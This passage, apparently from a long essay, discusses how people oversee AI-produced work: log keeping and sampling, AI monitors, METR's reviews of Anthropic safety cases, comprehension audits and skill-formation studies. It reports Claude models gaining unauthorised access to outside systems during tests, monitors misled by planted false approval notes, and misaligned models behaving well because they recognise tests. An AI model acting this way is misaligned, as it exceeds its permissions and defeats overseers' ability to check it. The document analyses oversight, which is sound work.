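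The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time a dispute can take. The Post Office suspended Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, in January 2008, and a jury convicted her in October 2010. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would have had none to give her lawyers. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose warrants it, and a careful lender would probably keep its logs for as long as customers can sue. But the operator first decides how long is enough, and a court may not review that decision until after the logs have been deleted.

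Regulators can demand the logs, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't give the person affected that right. She can use her data protection rights to ask for her own data and an explanation, as CK did. The phrase "under its control" leaves another gap, because a hospital may use a diagnostic model through a supplier's website, and the supplier may hold most of the record. The hospital could then meet its duty and still be unable to reconstruct a diagnosis. The Post Office was in much the same position with Fujitsu.

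### One reader and two million entries

Logs are much easier to store than to read. If an insurer's AI agents carry out two million actions a day and each takes up 10 kilobytes, a day's log is 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can read 960 in an eight-hour day, so the insurer would need more than 2,000 people to read each day's log.

She could read a random sample instead. If a share *q* of the actions are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is about

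(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one action in a thousand is faulty, there are 2,000 faults a day. She reads 960 actions a day, so if she recognises every fault she reads, the chance that she finds none that day is 0.999⁹⁶⁰, or about 38%. If she recognises only 60% of them, the chance rises to 56%.

Three or four readers would be enough to find a fault of this kind on 95% of days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect frequent faults, but it would almost always miss a rare disaster. If one of the two million actions wrongly cancels a hospital's insurance, a single reader has about one chance in 2,100 of seeing it. The election audits could rely on samples because a false result requires many wrong ballots, whereas here one wrong action can do all the damage.

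### AI systems that read the logs

The obvious solution is to have another AI system read everything. Suppose it flags 95% of faulty actions and mistakenly flags 1% of sound ones. It then flags 1,900 real faults and about 20,000 sound actions. A person can still read only 960 of these, so most flags go unread, but about 83 of the 960 will be real faults, compared with an average of about one in a random sample of the same size.

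AI companies already search their records this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

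Anthropic found the first three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The company then collected about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

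At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 38 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million, so no human team could realistically have replaced the AI reader. But anyone who relies on its result has to assume several things that the result doesn't show. The collection has to be complete, and the first search failed because its collection was not. The first scan has to look for the right signs, because the AI reader never receives what that scan discards. The AI reader must also recognise misconduct and report it. If it is the same model as the one it checks, or a closely related one, it may have the same blind spots. The logs can also contain text intended to mislead it, such as a false note that a human has already approved an action.

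A person can't easily confirm that the AI reader misses few faults. Suppose she checks 960 actions that the insurer's AI reader has passed and finds no faults. She can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the passed actions are faulty. That limit would allow some 6,000 faults a day, three times as many as there are, so her sample can't rule out that the AI reader catches no faults.

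The insurer would learn more by planting faults in the log and counting how many the reader catches, although planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, a problem that also applies to Wen's detector for flawed programs. The insurer could also use a reader from a different developer, or have two unrelated systems read the same log and look closely at where they disagree. These checks don't require the insurer's staff to be better than the agents at the agents' work, but somebody still has to decide whether a flagged action was wrong.

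### When a record takes the place of a review

Institutions had trouble reviewing decisions beyond their own expertise long before AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the problem in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Governments need expert agencies to manage complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the agencies do. Justice John Paul Stevens said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during deliberations over a 1984 case about air pollution.

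Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, argues that American law responded by replacing much of the review of a decision's substance with checks on the procedure behind it. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency kept a record, gave reasons and disclosed its evidence. When judges do review the substance, they often ask only whether the decision is plausible.

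These requirements made individual decisions easier to review, but as they accumulated, they made government as a whole hard to follow. Caputo calls this burden a "scrutability tax", where scrutability means how easily overseers and the public can understand what government does. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although the law asks only for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

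Caputo thinks AI could lower this cost by helping courts and the public question large records. He also proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI. The changes are easiest to follow in the case of the man who was refused a disability benefit by an agency after an AI debate.

The agency would keep a Model and System Dossier on each AI system it used, covering the system's purpose, versions, test results and monitoring. The dossier would be part of the official record that a court examines. The man's lawyer could use it to find out which version decided his claim and how well that version had performed in tests.

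The second change would require the agency to go through a legal process before making a model update that in effect amends the rule it applies. Replacing a model can change who receives a benefit as much as rewriting the rules would. The French Council's demand that authorities validate revisions to an algorithm has a similar aim.

Under the third, deference to audit, judges would check that the agency had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If it had, they would defer because of the audit, and no longer because of the agency's expertise.

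Caputo's own account of history gives good reason to worry about all three. The dossier is another record, the trigger sets off another procedure, and a court that defers to an audit is again checking whether somebody followed a procedure. Lawyers who want to delay an agency could argue that the dossier left something out or that a small update was material. Agencies would then write longer dossiers to protect themselves, much as they came to write 200-page introductions.

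Caputo anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that deference to audit rests on procedure, but expects the total burden to fall because an agency can reuse one evaluation for many decisions. Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours and covers 500,000 benefit claims in a year. That is about 14 seconds of work per claim, far less than a separate review of each would take. If the supplier replaces the model every two months and every replacement needs a new audit, the work rises to 86 seconds per claim, which is still low. But the saving could easily disappear if each replacement also led to public comments and a lawsuit.

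The proposals would do most good if the audits measured whether decisions were right. Auditors could take 1,000 claims that experienced assessors had examined thoroughly, run them through the system, and count how many people it wrongly refused. That figure would give a judge evidence about whether the system's decisions were right. An audit that only confirmed that the agency had tested its system and filed the results would not.

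Such an audit needs assessors who can establish the right answers. For decisions beyond human expertise, Caputo hopes that advances in interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and in methods for supervising AI may one day let courts verify an agency's reasoning more directly than they ever could with human officials. He considers this more speculative than the three changes, which he thinks agencies could make with current technology.

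### What METR could conclude from a safety case

AI companies have begun to write something like a dossier on their own models, called a safety case. It is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a safety case about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

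In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards that the report described.

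Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Better record-keeping can't fix the weakness they identified. Suppose that every safe model would produce a clean set of test results, but so would 60% of misaligned ones, because they recognise the tests and behave well. A clean record then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.7, even if the company documents it carefully and protects it with hash chains. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing, that the models lacked the ability to do great harm, will also weaken as models improve.

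METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development.

For two publications in November, METR had much more access, including extensive data that Anthropic does not publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

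METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with the wider access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say that it had relied on redacted material and describe it in general terms, but readers could not examine the material and judge it for themselves.

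Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' statements about safety are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could disagree about what the evidence means and tell a thorough investigator from one who favors the company.

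## Testing and teaching the people responsible for AI-produced work

Even after reading everything an AI company has recorded about a model, an outside investigator may not know whether the employees who approved the work understood it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI companies formally test employees' understanding and halt work that fails the test.

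Bodkin and colleagues worry most about the volume of AI-produced work, which they expect to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An expert with enough time could probably still follow most of the code AI writes now.

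### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors need to know the field as well as the staff do. They would preferably come from outside the company and spend months inside it, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They examine contributions, which are pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on one contribution, but the people who directed them and accepted the result must answer for all of it. An audit goes as follows:

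1. The auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a fall in review comments. They study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors answer questions. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or to compose an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
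4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling gaps in less important areas.
5. After a failure, the company pauses development and any release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts until the team shows that it now understands the work.

The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, because staff who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

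The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject.

| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

The requirement in the last row doesn't make anyone explain more than the industry as a whole understands. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything.

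### An audit of a training recipe

In an invented example, three researchers direct AI agents to improve how their company's next model learns mathematics. After running 240 small experiments, the agents recommend that mathematical text, including a large new collection of solved problems, make up 30% of the training data instead of 10% during the last tenth of training. A small test model trained this way scores 66% on a maths exam, up from 61%, and the researchers approve the change for the next big training run.

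An auditor notices that the researchers approved 9,000 lines of code with only four comments. On Monday she calls a meeting for Wednesday, where she first asks why they chose 30%. One researcher explains that the agents also tried 20% and 40%, and that at 40% the model's writing got worse. She then asks how they know the new collection doesn't contain the exam questions. Another researcher says that a filter removes them. When she asks to see it, he opens the code, and everyone in the room discovers that the filter runs before the agents add the new collection.

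The team passes the parts of the audit on its design and its decisions but fails the part on how the software behaves. That is enough to fail the whole audit, so the company has to delay the training run. The researchers move the filter, repeat the experiment, get 63%, and explain the corrected recipe to the auditor, who lets the run go ahead. She had also asked why mathematical text helps more at the end of training than at the beginning. None of the researchers could explain it, but this didn't count against them because nobody else in the industry could either.

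The auditor found an error here, but she was grading the team's understanding, not the quality of its work. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional engineer who gets a strange test result, reruns the test, and discards the first result without a good reason. The engineer can explain what happened and which causes were possible, so the team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Grading understanding gives people less reason to hide their mistakes, but it also makes a pass only indirect evidence that the work is right. Teams that understand their work presumably make fewer serious mistakes, and Bodkin and colleagues cite research on older software that found fewer defects after release when participation in code review was higher. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of research by AI agents.

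### Whether teams could bluff their way through

A comprehension audit would be a formality if teams that don't understand their work passed about as often as teams that do. Some tests of human overseers would have this problem. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a hypothetical checklist for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, with items such as whether the overseer has adequate training and a stop button. A hospital could tick every box for a doctor who never catches the AI's errors. As an alternative, the paper describes watching overseers at work for a set time and recording whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them.

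Follow-up questions make an audit harder to fake than a checklist. In another of Bodkin's fictional cases, a team describes its software fluently and justifies the design. When the auditor asks what happens to experiments that stop early, the team answers confidently. It fails only when the auditor then asks to see the relevant code. Other people had reviewed every change to that software, and it had passed all its automatic tests.

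Nobody has yet conducted a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading standards are immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure if one contribution in ten deserved to fail. Two auditors would work full-time for three months, about 1,000 hours between them. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting time to set up access. The pilot would succeed only if auditors who graded separately agreed at least 90% of the time.

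If the auditors in the pilot found no gaps, the company would not know whether the staff understood everything or the audit was too easy. It could find out by giving researchers two days to study another team's work and then having them defend it to the auditors as their own. The share who passed would estimate the audit's false acceptance rate, at least for people who had crammed.

Auditors' limited independence is another weakness. Few outside organisations have the necessary expertise, and those that do mostly depend on AI companies for access. A company may not invite back an auditor who halts an important release. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to require the audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

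### More code and thinner review

AI companies don't publish figures on how well their staff understand AI-written work, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public software projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI, comparing the first three months of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with October 2025 to June 2026.

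The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace. The share of changes reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% for those without such traces. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The large fall in human review was among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to below 30% by 2026.

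Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they left about 4 comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for changes without signs of AI use and 1.4 for changes with them.

Reviewers had not necessarily become careless, since the study's monthly figures suggest that they were reviewing more than before and still falling behind. Outside the bulk accounts, the figures imply that reviewers left about twice as many comments in spring 2026 as in early 2024, but on more than four times as much code. Some of the growth comes from new projects, and software may have taken over the comments on trivial matters. Reviewers inside AI companies, where AI writes a much larger share of the code, may be further behind, although data from public projects can't show this.

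### Learning less by using AI

Reviewers need skill as well as time, and relying on AI may keep them from acquiring that skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

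The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. AI saved them about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

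People who used AI in different ways got very different results.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
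| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who learned more may have been more curious or able to begin with. The study also lasted only about an hour, and it measured whether people gained new skills, not whether they lost existing ones.

Other experiments have found both harm and benefit to people's later performance without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved performance at the time but harmed later performance without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who benefited had mostly asked the assistant to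 explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

AI therefore seems to harm learning mainly when people use it instead of thinking for themselves. An audit could discourage this, because a researcher who may have to defend code next week has good reason to ask the AI how that code works. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

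### The least an overseer must understand

An audit needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. To reach it, an overseer must be able, without AI, to find faults in an answer that sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning when the system fails, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Excelling at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

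People responsible for AI-produced work need less than full expertise. Lin and colleagues say a doctor must be able to list the diagnoses that could explain the symptoms, notice contradictions, and know when a case needs someone else, but they don't expect her to diagnose every patient without AI. A hospital could test her by switching off the AI and giving her patient records with planted errors.

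Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses below the threshold rather than declining gradually. As long as the AI works well, an overseer who has forgotten how the task works looks just as competent as one who hasn't. The difference appears only when something goes wrong and she has to work out why. More accurate AI could make this worse by giving her fewer failures to learn from. The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier research into automation, not on any measurement of such a collapse. Lin and colleagues also give no number for the threshold in any particular job.

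They also expect people to complete tests of understanding without much thought if their employer rewards speed. A doctor who must write down her reasoning 40 times a day before seeing the AI's answer will soon write the same sentence every time. Lin and colleagues suggest reserving such prompts for unusual, uncertain or high-stakes cases. Comprehension audits avoid some of this problem because they are rare and the questions differ each time.

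When people can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues say the organisation can redesign the system so that people do more of the reasoning, narrow the person's role and add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to somebody who can exercise it. Where a job makes real checking impossible, they would hold its designers accountable. This would at least prevent the scapegoating that Green warned about.

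### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists have already introduced a milder test. The *Call for Papers* for the June 2027 meeting of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, requires authors to submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. At least one author must appear in the video. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk.

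STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. Such talks would defeat much of the purpose of a conference, which is for people to learn from each other. Under such a rule, Alpöge might have had to wait before submitting his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

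The video requirement is one of several experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Despite the limit, submissions roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on STOC's public list. The organisers had expected up to 1,600 or so.

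STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the videos, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, which is manageable. The greater weakness is that reviewers can't interrupt a recording, so an author could read out an AI-written script without facing the second question that exposed the team in Bodkin's example. Short live conversations about a random sample of papers would probably reveal more than a video for every paper.

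Other conferences may follow. In the *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers how FOCS, a similar conference, should change its reviewing and format.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

These tests assume that people could understand the work if they made the effort. When an AI system knows things that no human does, somebody first has to find out what it knows and put it in a form people can learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted new ideas from the program and taught them to four grandmasters.

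An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains the method in detail. At one layer of its network, AlphaZero represents each chess position as a list of 16,384 numbers. Before moving, it also explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers assumed that some concept explains this preference, and that a weighted sum of the numbers can detect it. They looked for a list of weights *v* such that

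*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

after every move, where *z*⁺ is the list for the position in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is the list for the position in a rejected one. They chose the weights with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple.

Suppose AlphaZero represented each position with only two numbers. In the continuation it prefers, the positions after one and two moves are (3, 1) and (5, 2). In the one it rejects, they are (1, 4) and (2, 2). The weights (1, 0), which pick out the first number, meet the condition because 3 is greater than 1 and 5 is greater than 2. The weights (0, 1) fail because 1 is less than 4. The researchers now know that whatever the first number measures may explain AlphaZero's choice, although they don't yet have a name for it.

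This method produces many candidates, and most of them are useless for teaching. Some are ideas that people already have, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept was worth keeping if this helped the student more than training on random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
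- **Novelty:** They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidate concepts remained after screening. The four grandmasters, who included former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on some of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried new puzzles. All of them found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the usual human rules. In one position, most players would attack by using a rook to capture a pawn or piece on the enemy king's side of the board.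 AlphaZero instead moves its queen to its own back row to regroup on the other side.

The results are encouraging because the students were among the best players in the world, so the concepts were probably new to them. But the study had only four students and compared their scores with their own earlier ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum can detect, and the researchers chose those that a student could learn. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many, and the grandmasters still could not have checked most of its moves.

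### Teaching outside chess

People who teach an idea discovered by a machine also need it to spread beyond their first few students. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learned a task from earlier participants over several generations, and some groups began with machine players that had found a better strategy. People in those groups earned about 405 points more per attempt than people in the other groups in the first generation after the machines, and about 229 more in the fourth. The strategy survived after the machines were gone. Some of it may have been lost between generations, but the two estimates are too uncertain to tell.

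Written explanations have been less successful. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations from language models could teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to study. Participants trained on electrical circuits, then had to apply the strategy to two related subjects. Some learned on their own, some with the models' explanations, and some with short explanations by experts. The researchers concluded that the models' explanations were not yet good enough. The models of 2026 may well produce better ones, but companies would need to test this before relying on them to prepare staff for an audit.

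*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach through conversation, giving examples and setting quizzes to find out what the student has missed. The student then has to predict how the concept applies to new cases. Auditors could similarly ask researchers both to explain a training recipe and to predict what would happen if the share of mathematical text rose to 50%, then run the experiment. The prediction would be a better test of understanding, because a fluent speaker can give a convincing explanation of a recipe she doesn't understand.

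### A brake on development

A test that people can't easily bluff through will sometimes stop work. Suppose AI agents complete 40 contributions a month in one department, and its staff have time to understand ten of them. If two of the 40 were chosen at random for audit, the staff would fail at least one audit about 94% of the time. The department would have to slow the agents down, hire more people, or find a faster way to learn.

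Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means nothing if the person approving doesn't understand the work, and that a lack of understanding gives companies a clearer reason to stop than most alternatives do. Researchers disagree about how much automation of AI research is too much, and about which warning signs would show that it has become dangerous. An auditor doesn't have to settle either question to find out whether a team understands its own software.

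Critics can reply that this would sacrifice too much. In this example, the department would have to hold back 30 of its 40 contributions, some of which might make models safer or help to find new medicines. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". It is unclear where detailed understanding of each contribution would fit in such a company. Some researchers and start-ups want to automate AI research completely, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that these groups also regard its safety as an unsolved problem.

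Competition discourages companies from pausing, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and may end up with less influence over how the technology develops. Competition might also lead a company to quietly lower the pass mark or tell its auditors to concentrate on easy contributions. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and think that binding rules for all competing companies would be the strongest remedy. But a national law would not bind a rival abroad, and they don't claim that audits would deal with people who run automated research on openly available models.

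The delay from an audit also depends on why people don't understand the work. If there is too much of it, the experts could follow any single contribution given enough time, and an audit forces the company to give them that time. The researchers with the misplaced filter lost some days but avoided training an expensive model on exam questions. That seems a reasonable trade, and AI that explains its work well would shorten the delay.

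The case is different when the work is too difficult to understand. Suppose the agents recommend changing a model's learning rate in 17 irregular steps, and the resulting models do better on every test. The researchers can describe the steps, the experiments and the results, but nobody can say why this schedule works. One auditor might fail the team for not knowing the reason for a design choice, which it is required to understand deeply. Another might pass the team because they consider this an unexplained fact about how models behave, which the team doesn't have to understand.

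The strict auditor would make the company give up the kind of discovery that only a superhuman system can make. The lenient auditor would allow it, but because her exemption covers whatever the industry doesn't understand, she would demand less as AI systems made more such discoveries. She would still require somebody to know what had changed, how the team had tested it and how to reverse it. That knowledge is useful when a model starts to misbehave, but the company would still not know beforehand whether the new schedule was safe.
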